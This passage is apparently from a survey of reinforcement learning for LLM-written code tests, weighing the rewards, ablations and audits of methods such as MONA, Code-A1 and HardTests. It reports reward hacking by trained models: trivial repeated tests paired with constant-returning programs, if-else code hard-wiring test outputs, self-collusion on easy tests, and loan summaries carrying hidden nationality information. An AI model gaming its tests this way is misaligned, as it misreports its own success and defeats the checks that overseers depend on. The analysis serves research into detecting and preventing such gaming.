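Fan and colleagues found that the selection rules could also become less reliable during training as the model's programs and tests changed, which they call *selector drift*. To counter it, they used ten tasks with reference solutions and trusted tests to readjust the rule before each step. The 7-billion-parameter model then wrote correct programs 42.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the best version without labels and 43.2% when every task had a reference solution and trusted tests. Some of these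 differences may be due to chance. Fan and colleagues report no repeated runs, and giving the best label-free version the same ten tasks without readjusting its rule lowered its score from 39.8% to 37.1%.

*CoSPlay* (2026) uses agreement without training a model. It repeatedly improves a pool of programs and a pool of tests, replacing tests that don't separate any of the programs. It allows that a test every program fails may be valid but hard. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of valid tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, and the success rate of program selection rose from 22.1% to 33.2%. The generator can't learn to exploit the rules because its parameters don't change, but the process can still keep tests that share the programs' mistakes.

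### Using a model as the judge

A training system could also use another model to judge each test. *RM-RF* (2026) presents a model that predicts, without running a test, whether it will compile and run, increase coverage and improve the mutation score. This saves computing time, but a generator trained on the predictions could learn to write tests that score well without being effective. DeepSeek avoided neural judges on reasoning tasks because of this risk. Occasionally running the highest-scoring tests would reveal wrong predictions wherever a suitable program exists.

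A judge that scores only validity would recreate the incentives of the accuracy reward, even if it made no mistakes. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) includes a task of this kind, in which a model is given a problem and two tests with different inputs and must pick the test with the correct output. Models predict outputs correctly more often for easy inputs, so a judge could beat chance by choosing the test with the easier input. A generator trained on that judge's choices would get more reward for easy tests, whether or not it had predicted their outputs correctly.

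## What goes wrong when the same model writes both the code and the tests?

Some training systems have one model write both programs and the tests that score them. This removes the need for human-written tests, but it gives the model another incentive to write easy tests. Suppose a model answers the largest-number task with program C, which returns the last element, and writes the valid tests T2, T3 and T4. C passes only T3, so if the reward is the share of tests passed, the model gets 0.33. It could raise the reward to 1 by fixing the program, but it could get the same reward with much less work by keeping C and submitting only T1, [5] → 5.

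An accuracy reward favors easy tests because their outputs are easy to predict. When the same model also writes the code, it benefits from easy tests in a second way, because they let its wrong programs pass. This second incentive affects the tests only if training credits them for the program's success. In *MONA* (January 2025, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar and colleagues compared training with and without that credit.

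### What ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model

The experiment used short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each attempt had two steps:

1. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a problem and wrote ten tests. A frozen copy graded each test on whether its input was allowed and its output correct, but was not asked to judge how well the tests covered the problem.
2. The model read the problem and its own tests, then wrote a program. Its reward was the share of those tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

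Both versions of training used the same rewards. They differed in what counted towards the tests:

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_{\text{tests}} + r_{\text{code}} \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_{\text{tests}}$$

The program's own training signal was r_code in both cases.

The reward for tests had only a tenth of the weight of the reward for code, so the extra reward for passing the model's own tests could outweigh the penalty for writing a wrong one. If one of the ten tests has the wrong expected output, the grader's average falls by 0.07, which lowers the total reward by only 0.007 after weighting. If the program passes that test, the code reward rises by 0.1. Ordinary training would therefore reward a wrong test as long as it matched the model's wrong program.

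The model learned a safer strategy of writing correct tests that almost any program could pass. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary version tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

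By about 500 steps, the ordinary version typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it repeated [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] → [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that call saves eight characters, which reduces the length penalty and gives the wrong program 0.016 more reward. Later in training, the ordinary version settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returns a constant. On the largest-number task, this would mean ten copies of [5] → 5 and a program that always returns 5.

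Farquhar and colleagues also ran the programs on separate, high-quality tests that weren't used in training. In their plots of ten runs per method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the model's own tests but lower on the separate ones. The plots show a clear gap between apparent and true performance, though the paper doesn't quantify it.

The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is elsewhere. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement, but they think it also affected which strategies the model tried.

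### Why did MONA's tests stay useful?

MONA removes the reward for making tests easier to pass but doesn't add one for catching bugs. Ten copies of a correct test could still get full marks from a grader that checked only correctness. Filan (2025) raised this objection in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the MONA researchers. Lindner replied that the grader probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

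Lindner expected that such a version would still avoid trivial tests, because it would reward them no more than other correct tests and the model wouldn't start out writing them. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. Evidence from Liang and colleagues supports Filan's doubt. Their NoKill generators wrote no programs, yet their inputs became less likely to reveal bugs when the reward ignored bugs. A model that sometimes gets outputs wrong earns more by writing easy tests, even if the grader rewards all correct tests equally. MONA's good tests may therefore have depended on a grader that went beyond its instructions.

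### What MONA gives up

A model trained with MONA can't learn from the later consequences of its tests. If an unusual kind of test helps the model write better programs but the grader gives it no credit, ordinary training could still reinforce it, whereas MONA could not. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because a strategy that people don't understand may be either very good or a way of exploiting the reward. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring for reward hacking is the better first step.

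The grader also has to judge the tests without seeing the results of the next step. In a separate experiment, one step summarised a loan application and the next made the decision. When the researchers scored each summary by the decision a frozen model made from it, the summaries began to carry hidden information about nationality, which the model was supposed to ignore. Scoring tests by how well a frozen coding model passes them would create a similar problem, because easy tests would again earn more.

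MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe programs that used a long if-else statement to return the expected output for each test. Better tests don't remove this shortcut if the model can read them before writing the program. The length penalty outweighed the reward from the shortcut, because a separate case for every test takes a lot of code.

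### Two models with opposed rewards

In *Code-A1* (March 2026), Wang and colleagues trained one model to write programs and another to break them. Both started from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. For each of 9,688 difficult Python tasks, training worked as follows:

1. The coding model wrote eight programs.
2. The testing model read the task and one of the programs, then wrote eight suites of five tests aimed at that program. It did this for every program.
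3. The software ran the tests on a reference solution, corrected wrong outputs and discarded calls that crashed or repeated.
4. It ran each program on the remaining tests and on a store of tests that earlier programs had failed.

Wang and colleagues call this store the Mistake Book. Each test in it has a count that goes up when a program fails the test and down when one passes. The software removes a test when its count reaches zero. The store filled up during the first of three passes through the training tasks and began to affect rewards in the second, after about 38 of the 111 updates.

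Let p_old be the share of stored tests that a program passes and p_new the share of new ones. The coding reward and the difficulty part of the testing reward are

$$R_{\text{code}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}+p_{\text{new}}}{2} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{difficulty}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}}+1}{2}$$

For the coding model, p_new is an average over the eight new suites. When the store has no tests for a task, the rewards are p_new and 1 - p_new. The testing model's full reward weights difficulty and validity equally.

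If a program passes 60% of the stored tests and 20% of a new suite, the difficulty reward is 0.7. If the two percentages were swapped, it would be 0.3. Wang and colleagues intend this comparison to push the testing model towards harder tests than before. In GRPO, however, the pass rate on the stored tests, p_old, does not have this effect. The eight suites in a group all target the same program, so they share the same p_old, which cancels out when the training system subtracts the group average. The reward's division by two still has an effect, because it halves the weight of difficulty relative to validity once a task has stored failures.

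The coding model's eight programs can differ in p_old, so the store affects which programs training reinforces. Consistent with this, removing the store lowered the coding model's average score from 56.95% to 55.78%, while the testing model's combined score for validity and mutation barely changed. Its tests became slightly less valid and caught slightly more mutants, as expected when difficulty regains its full weight, though the changes are small enough to be chance.

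### Is it safer to use two models?

A test writer that can see the program can target specific bugs. Wang and colleagues argue that this access is unsafe when the same model writes both the code and the tests, because the model could choose tests that its own program is likely to pass. They call this *self-collusion*, and say that the reward for passing code would offset the penalty for weak tests.

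The offset is easy to calculate for a model trained on the sum of both rewards. With an empty store and validity v, the sum is

$$p_{\text{new}} + \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{2} = \frac{1+v+p_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

Program C earns a reward of 1.5 with the easy test, T1, but 1.17 with T2 to T4. A correct program earns 1.5 with T2 to T4. Switching to the easy test therefore raises the reward as much as fixing the program, even though the testing role officially gets more reward for causing failures.

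But sharing one model doesn't by itself create the incentive to collude, because a system doesn't have to train on the sum of the two roles' rewards. It can reward tests only for the testing role and programs only for the coding role, much as MONA does, so that a test gets no reward when the program passes.

*Code-A1* doesn't measure collusion directly. To prevent collusion, its one-model baseline, called self-play, wrote tests without seeing the programs. This table compares the percentage of each method's programs that were correct, averaged over three benchmarks.

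| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Human-written tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model, programs hidden from the tester | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Two models, programs shown (*Code-A1*) | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

*Code-A1* came first at every model size, but its lead over human-written tests was at most about 1 point, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The baseline's tests scored higher than *Code-A1*'s on mutants at all three sizes (28.91% against 26.41% for the smallest model), so they don't appear to have collapsed into trivial ones. *Code-A1* had more valid tests.

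Wang and colleagues ran ablations on the smallest model, removing parts of the method. One of these helps separate the effect of using two models from the effect of showing the program. The combined test score is again validity multiplied by the mutation score.

| Design | Correct programs (%) | Combined test score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, programs hidden | 55.88 | 6.76 |
| Two models, programs hidden | 55.00 | 5.59 |
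| Two models, programs shown | 56.95 | 7.14 |

Two models did slightly worse than one when the programs were hidden, and did better only when the testing model could read them. The comparison lacks a single model that can read the programs when it writes tests. If its tests became trivial, that would support using separate models. If they didn't, one model might get the same benefit without the need to train a second.

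Separation also leaves the coding model with an incentive to mislead the testing model. The coding model gets a higher reward if something in its program, such as a misleading comment, leads the testing model to write weaker tests. The testing model has the opposite incentive, because its reward is higher if it finds the bug anyway.

Much of the benefit may not require two models to train against each other. Wang and colleagues trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter coding model using fixed sets of tests from different sources, so the model had no way to make its tests easier. With tests from the trained *Code-A1* generator, 56.75% of the model's programs were correct, close to the 56.95% from the full method. Human-written tests gave 56.23%, and tests from the untrained generator gave 55.40%.

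The trained model's tests were less impressive for choosing between programs. In an experiment with the 3-billion-parameter models, the untrained coder got 60.84% of problems right without selection. Selecting among 16 programs with the untrained model's tests raised this to 65.13%, and *Code-A1*'s tests raised it to 65.82%. In this experiment, the testing model didn't have the access to programs that it had during training.

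### Agreement between a model's own code and tests

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents Sol-Ver, a method that trains one model to write both code and tests without reference solutions. The model, an open version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, writes several programs and a set of tests for each problem. If at least one program passes all the tests, the system treats that program and the tests as correct. It then trains the model to imitate them and prefer them to rejected alternatives.

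Program C and the padded suite would qualify, because C returns the right answer for every one-element list. Lin and colleagues noticed that programs can exploit tests with identical outputs, so they select tests with different outputs and try to cover every branch of the program. The padded suite meets both conditions, because its outputs run from 1 to 10 and program C has no branches. The system would therefore train the model on a wrong program and ten tests that don't expose the error.

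Three rounds of training still improved both skills. On LiveCodeBench, the share of correct programs rose from 18.23% to 27.24%, and accuracy at predicting test outputs rose from 20.14% to 41.50%. The benchmark supplied the inputs for the second measure, so the model couldn't improve its score by choosing easier ones.

Bug detection improved much less. The share of flawed programs that passed the model's tests fell only from 20.76% to 18.63% on LiveCodeBench, and from 12.75% to 9.60% on MBPP, a set of simpler problems. Each benchmark had 400 flawed programs, so these drops amount to about 9 and 13 programs. The measure is also hard to interpret because a flawed program can fail a test whose expected output is wrong. More accurate expected outputs reduce these false detections, which could hide some improvement in genuine ones.

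Two more recent methods try to avoid relying on this kind of agreement. *CoSPlay*, which improves tests without training the model, looks for tests that only a few programs pass. It treats this as a sign that the test and those programs may share a mistake, and asks the model for a new test that avoids the same pattern. In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between writing programs and writing adversarial inputs without expected outputs. This prevents the model from supplying a wrong expected output, but makes it harder to catch a program that runs without errors and returns the wrong result.

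### From easy tests to impossible ones

Opposed rewards could lead a test generator to write tests that no program can pass, instead of tests that every program passes. *Code-A1* prevents the crudest form of this by correcting wrong expected outputs before any program runs, so a test such as [5] → 1,000 becomes [5] → 5.

A valid test can still be too hard for the coding model to learn from. Wang and colleagues rely partly on the validity reward to prevent this. The testing model has to predict each output itself, so it is less likely to earn that reward with extremely difficult inputs.

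The researchers tested this by having the testing model write only inputs, with the reference supplying the outputs. Training moved towards difficult tests faster. When the testing model then had to write complete tests, only 11.18% were valid, compared with 27.05% for the full method. Its combined score was 2.43, below both the full method's 7.14 and the untrained model's 3.63. The coding model's score barely changed, at 56.59% compared with 56.95%. Predicting outputs during training therefore greatly improved the testing model's skill, but the experiment gives little evidence that harder tests stopped the coding model from learning.

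Easy tests can also return. Once the coding model solves a task, only validity separates the suites, as in UTRL.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, addressed both extremes in the reward itself. They trained one model to invent programming puzzles and solve them. In one kind of puzzle, the model writes a program and an input, Python runs the program, and the model must then predict the output. The answer key is always right because the puzzle is defined by the program. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for inventing the puzzle is

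$$R_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1-s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Trivial and impossible puzzles both earn nothing. Suppose the model makes n independent attempts, each with probability q of success. The expected reward is then

$$1-q-(1-q)^n$$

With eight attempts, the average reward is highest when q, the model's chance of solving the puzzle on each attempt, is about 26%. A puzzle that the model solves 1% of the time earns only 0.07 on average, because all eight attempts usually fail.

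In another kind of puzzle, the model writes a program from examples. Zhao and colleagues show it half of the examples and check the program on the other half, which discourages the if-else shortcut seen in MONA. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way raised its average score on programming benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%, and on mathematics from 23.9% to 39.1%. These results don't measure how well the model writes tests.

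The same reward could discourage useful tests in a test generator. If all eight programs start their maximum at 0, as program A does, they all fail T4, [-2, -1, -4] → -1. The rule would then treat T4 as impossible and give it no reward, although it exposes a bug that every program shares. Running a reference solution would show that T4 is valid, which can't be determined from agreement among the model's own programs.

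## How can one check whether a trained generator has gamed its reward?

A generator's training reward can rise because it predicts outputs better or because it chooses easier inputs, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish the two. A falling reward is also ambiguous. UTRL's detection reward dropped when Lee and colleagues improved the coding model, although the test generator hadn't become worse.

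It helps to record separately, as Liang and colleagues do, how many tests are valid, how many faulty programs the inputs could expose, and how many the suite actually catches. But the last two numbers depend on which faulty programs the researchers use.

### A perfect score can hide a blind spot

The searching suite catches programs A, B and C. A new program D (not the earlier D, which didn't compile) finds the largest of the first hundred numbers and ignores the rest. D passes all the suite's valid tests, because their lists have only three numbers. Exposing it takes a list of more than a hundred numbers, such as a hundred 0s followed by a 1. The suite therefore scores 100% on a bank of A, B and C, 75% if D is added, and 0% on a bank of programs that go wrong only on long lists.

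The simplest check is to score the generator on faulty programs that were not used in training. This shows whether it has specialised in particular programs, but if the new programs contain the same kinds of bugs as the training programs, the check can miss a weakness on other kinds. In *ATGen*, for example, Li and colleagues collected both their training bugs and their evaluation bugs from GPT-4o-mini, so their attack rates don't show how well the generator detects bugs from other sources.

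Small banks can also miss rare bugs. If 5% of the wrong programs for a task share D's mistake, a random sample of eight has a 66% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 19 has a 38% chance. Liang and colleagues used banks of at most 19 programs. They removed exact copies, but they point out that programs with different code can still contain the same fault.

Testing a generator on real wrong submissions instead of inserted faults covers a wider range of bugs. MIST-RL's mutation rules change operators and constants, so none of the five mutants of the largest-number function stops after a hundred numbers. A person could easily make that mistake by reserving too little space for the list. The choice of bugs can also change whether a generator appears to have improved. Huang and colleagues' plain GRPO generator improved only on mutants.

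Many real submissions fail because they are too slow, and tests often miss them. In the benchmark *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1's tests caught 42.0% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that exceeded the time limit. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem in which a program must find the longest run of moves to the right along a row of squares without moving to a higher square. One slow solution restarts its count from every square. It passes a test with 20 squares, but on 100,000 squares of steadily falling height it needs about five billion steps.

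### Checking correct programs too

A suite that rejects every program catches every bug, so an audit needs correct programs as well as buggy ones. *AetherCode* (2025), a programming benchmark, treats a test suite as a classifier and measures both the share of correct programs the suite accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects.

Tests that reject more wrong programs can also reject more correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra generated tests for one problem reduced the share of wrong programs accepted from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of supposedly correct programs accepted also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. Such a drop isn't always bad, because some of the newly rejected programs may contain bugs that the old tests missed. But on another problem, the new inputs were so demanding that most correct programs ran out of time. The only way to distinguish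 these cases is to inspect the rejected programs.

Even a suite that does well on both measures can be unreliable when most programs are wrong. Let π be the share of all candidate programs that are correct, s the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and f the share of wrong programs that it accepts. The share of accepted programs that are really correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

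*Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a system for generating tests, accepts 91.4% of correct programs and rejects 87.8% of wrong ones. If half of the candidates are correct, its precision is 88%. If only 5% are correct, as may happen when a weak model attempts hard problems, precision falls to 28%. (This is the precision of a suite's verdicts on programs, whereas the accuracy reward measures the precision of the tests themselves.)

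### How often do weak suites accept wrong programs?

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong. In CodeContests, 46% of the programs that pass give the right answers but are too slow for the human-written tests.

The HardTests dataset provides stronger test suites for 26,600 problems. GPT-4o wrote a few small inputs directly and wrote programs to generate the rest. Some of these programs draw random inputs from the allowed range, while others target flawed solutions that GPT-4o imagined, such as slow ones. Another program checks that each input obeys the rules of the task. Up to eight human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and the system accepts these outputs only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

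He et al. compared it with two existing datasets, using official verdicts on each program. They judged ten programs from each of three models on each of 1,253 problems, and ten human submissions on each of 800 problems. The table shows precision averaged over four difficulty levels.

| Programs judged | TACO's tests (%) | CodeContests' tests (%) | HardTests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
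| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 | 61.8 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 |
| Human submissions | 81.5 | 77.9 | 79.1 |

On the hardest problems, only 17.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed HardTests. HardTests also accepted more of the correct programs. Among human submissions, however, those that passed TACO's tests were slightly more likely to be correct than those that passed HardTests. He et al. attribute this to slow programs, which made up 30.0% of the models' wrong programs but only 14.9% of the humans'. Which suite is better therefore depends partly on whether models or humans wrote the programs.

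Precision on the 7-billion-parameter model's programs fell from 79.2% to 42.4% when the tests used only inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. Most trained generators also write their inputs directly, so they may well share this weakness. An audit with only short inputs wouldn't reveal it.

### Comparing rankings

Another check is to rank programs by how many generated tests they pass, then compare the ranking with one from trusted tests, as Lee and colleagues did. A simpler version is to check only whether the top-ranked program is correct. Prasad and colleagues, for example, sampled ten programs per problem, generated three tests for each program, and pooled the tests to choose the best one.

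Agreement in ranking can hide the same blind spot. If the trusted tests also contain only short lists, both suites rank program D level with the reference solution and agree perfectly. Easy tests can also produce a high correlation when most of the programs are obviously broken, because such programs fail even easy tests. Choosing the top program is a harder check because the suite has to separate correct programs from nearly correct ones, but this check is uninformative on tasks where the sampled programs are all correct or all wrong.

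### Do better tests produce better coding models?

If the tests are meant for training a coding model, the most direct check is to train one with them and measure its programs with independent tests. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. They evaluated the models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

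| Training tests | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| TACO | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

Training on TACO's tests slightly lowered the model's single-attempt success rate. Within ten attempts, the model trained on HardTests solved 68 of the 105 problems and the one trained on TACO solved 60. The gain is useful, but it comes from one run per dataset and a small set of problems. In another experiment on the same problems, He and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own earlier solutions. Imitating randomly chosen solutions gave a lower single-attempt score (32.8%) than imitating only wrong ones (34.0%), which suggests that gaps of a point or two are mostly noise.

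*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a similar design. A language model writes one program to check the task's constraints and another to generate inputs, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. The system then reduces each suite to about 20 tests, chosen mainly for catching wrong solutions written by models of different sizes. With DeepSeek-R1 as the language model, the full suites caught 95.6% of wrong programs and the reduced ones 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. Ye and colleagues produced the programs for this evaluation by the same method as those used to choose the tests, so the reduced suites might do worse on bugs from other sources.

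They also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with several sets of tests. KodCode is a collection of synthetic programming tasks with generated tests. The average covers LiveCodeBench and the stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.9 | 57.2 |
| KodCode, 10,000 random problems | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| KodCode, filtered | 17.5 | 57.7 |
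| KodCode, filtered, with *Themis* tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |
| TACO, original tests | 18.7 | 57.9 |
| TACO, with *Themis* tests | 20.1 | 59.4 |

With the random KodCode problems, the training reward quickly approached 1, but the average benchmark score fell slightly. Ye and colleagues attribute this to tests that accepted wrong programs, which left GRPO with nearly equal rewards and little to learn from. Filtering out easy problems and those with too few tests helped, and adding better tests helped more. On TACO, the *Themis* tests beat the originals by 0.8 to 1.8 points for all four models. (This range uses a corrected average for Qwen2.5-7B. The printed average is 56.7, but the scores beside it average 53.9.) Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs.

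*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that training with a weak test suite had almost no effect on performance on new tasks. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, with five random seeds for each of two suites, a weak one with about three tests per task and a strong one with about 105. Zhang registered the main comparisons before running them. Models trained with the weak suite earned 8.37 points more training reward than those trained with the strong suite, but scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, with a 90% interval for the gap of -0.42 to 0.74.

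One reason may be that a weak suite gives correct and wrong programs the same reward, so it doesn't favour the wrong ones when both are present. It can reinforce wrong programs alone only when no correct one passes. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak suite, the strong suite would have rejected all of the passing programs. When Zhang examined the rewarded programs that the strong suite rejected, only about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems in the strong suite.

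This result covers small models, short tasks and 400 training steps. TACO's tests let through a much larger share of wrong programs on hard problems, so they could do more damage. The result still shows that a coding model can turn out equally well with much weaker tests, so a good coding model is poor evidence of a good test generator.

Zhang also describes a check that needs little compute and no training. It samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measures what share of those that pass the weak suite fail the strong one. This share predicted well which tasks would later reward programs that the strong suite rejects (rank correlation 0.80). The same check could show where a generator's tests are weak, but only for mistakes that the sampled programs make and the stronger suite catches.

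### Are gaps of half a point informative?

Wang and colleagues trained *Code-A1*'s smallest coding model on fixed sets of tests. Here are the full results, with the untrained model for comparison.

| Source of the tests | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | BigCodeBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.42 | 60.87 | 29.34 | 51.21 |
| Humans | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| Untrained generator | 69.68 | 63.66 | 32.85 | 55.40 |
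| Supervised generator | 71.49 | 64.24 | 32.93 | 56.22 |
| *Code-A1* generator | 71.67 | 64.42 | 34.17 | 56.75 |

Even the untrained generator's tests improved the coding model by 4.2 points, while the best and worst sources differ by only 1.35 points. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but Zhang's experiment gives a rough idea of the noise because it started from the same coding model. Zhang's 90% intervals, from five pairs of runs, extend about 0.6 to 0.8 points to either side, so the difference within a single pair of runs has a standard deviation of roughly the same size.

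By that measure, the *Code-A1* generator's lead of about half a point over human-written tests and over the supervised generator could easily be due to chance. It was also slightly behind the human tests on BigCodeBench. Its lead of 1.35 points over the untrained generator is about twice the standard deviation, so it is more likely real, but a few more runs could still overturn it. The table therefore supports the claim that generated tests can roughly replace human-written ones for this model, but not that they are better.

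### How easy tests distort a coding model's reward

The result also depends on how the coding model earns its reward. *Code-A1* rewards it for its pass rate, the share of tests its program passes, so the mix of tests can determine which mistakes training reinforces.

Suppose a coding model writes only programs A, B and C for the largest-number task. B needs only a small fix, but C uses the wrong method. Now suppose we add ten easy tests to the valid tests T2, T3 and T4. The easy tests run from [1, 2] → 2 to [1, 11] → 11, and the largest number comes last in each.

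| Program | Pass rate on T2–T4 | GRPO advantage | Pass rate with ten easy tests added | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starts at 0) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| B (skips last) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.15 | -1.41 |
| C (returns last) | 0.33 | -1.41 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The easy tests reverse the training signal for B and C, so the model learns to return the last number. Adding ten tests on one-element lists instead would leave the advantages unchanged, because all three programs pass them. Easy tests distort the signal when they repeatedly check something that one wrong program happens to get right.

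Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found similar reversals in real training. One program that multiplied enormous numbers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and received a higher reward than a program with a better method and a small error. They also examined 392 tasks where none of the model's 16 attempts was fully correct, using DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether each attempt was close to a correct solution or took an unhelpful approach. In 36.5% of the 318 tasks with both kinds of attempt, an unhelpful attempt had the highest pass rate. In 57.4% of all 392 tasks, training would reinforce at least one unhelpful attempt while discouraging a nearly correct one. The 57.4% figure is less certain, because it fell as low as 21.5% with other judges and instructions, while the 36.5% figure stayed between 28.8%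 and 37.4%.

The pass-rate reward didn't produce better coding models than a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO, the pass-rate reward led to 40.9% success on a single attempt and 55.6% within 16 attempts, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% for the all-or-nothing reward. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

Under an all-or-nothing reward, easy tests do no harm as long as the suite also contains a test that catches the bug, but a single invalid test can deny every correct program its reward. A generator with many easy tests and a few revealing ones could therefore look good under this rule and bad under another, and the reverse could hold for a generator whose tests are revealing but occasionally wrong.

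### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

Papers measure detection in different ways. Liang and colleagues count the programs caught by at least one of five tests. *ATGen*'s attack rate is how often a single test catches a single program. The searching suite scores 100% on programs A, B and C by the first method. Its four tests and the three programs form 12 pairs, of which only four are valid detections, so it scores 33% by the second method. Adding program D lowers these figures to 75% and 25%. Larger suites tend to raise the first figure but not the second.

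Wang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter coding model beat a 7-billion-parameter one trained with CURE. But their model was built on one specialised in programming, while the CURE model was built on a general-purpose one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that methods also rely on different sources of supervision. UTRL needs reference solutions and CURE needs trusted tests, so when the two are compared, they differ in supervision as well as reward.

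Reimplementing a competing method on the same data removes some of these differences but can introduce others. For example, Huang and colleagues' version of MIST-RL wrote much longer suites than the original. For problems from one website, He and colleagues had to rebuild the CodeContests procedure because its developers hadn't released their code. Liang and colleagues instead compared simplified rewards under identical conditions, and warn that these are not reproductions of UTRL, CURE or *Ockhamareto*. Their experiment can show how adding a detection term affects one model, but it can't rank the published systems.
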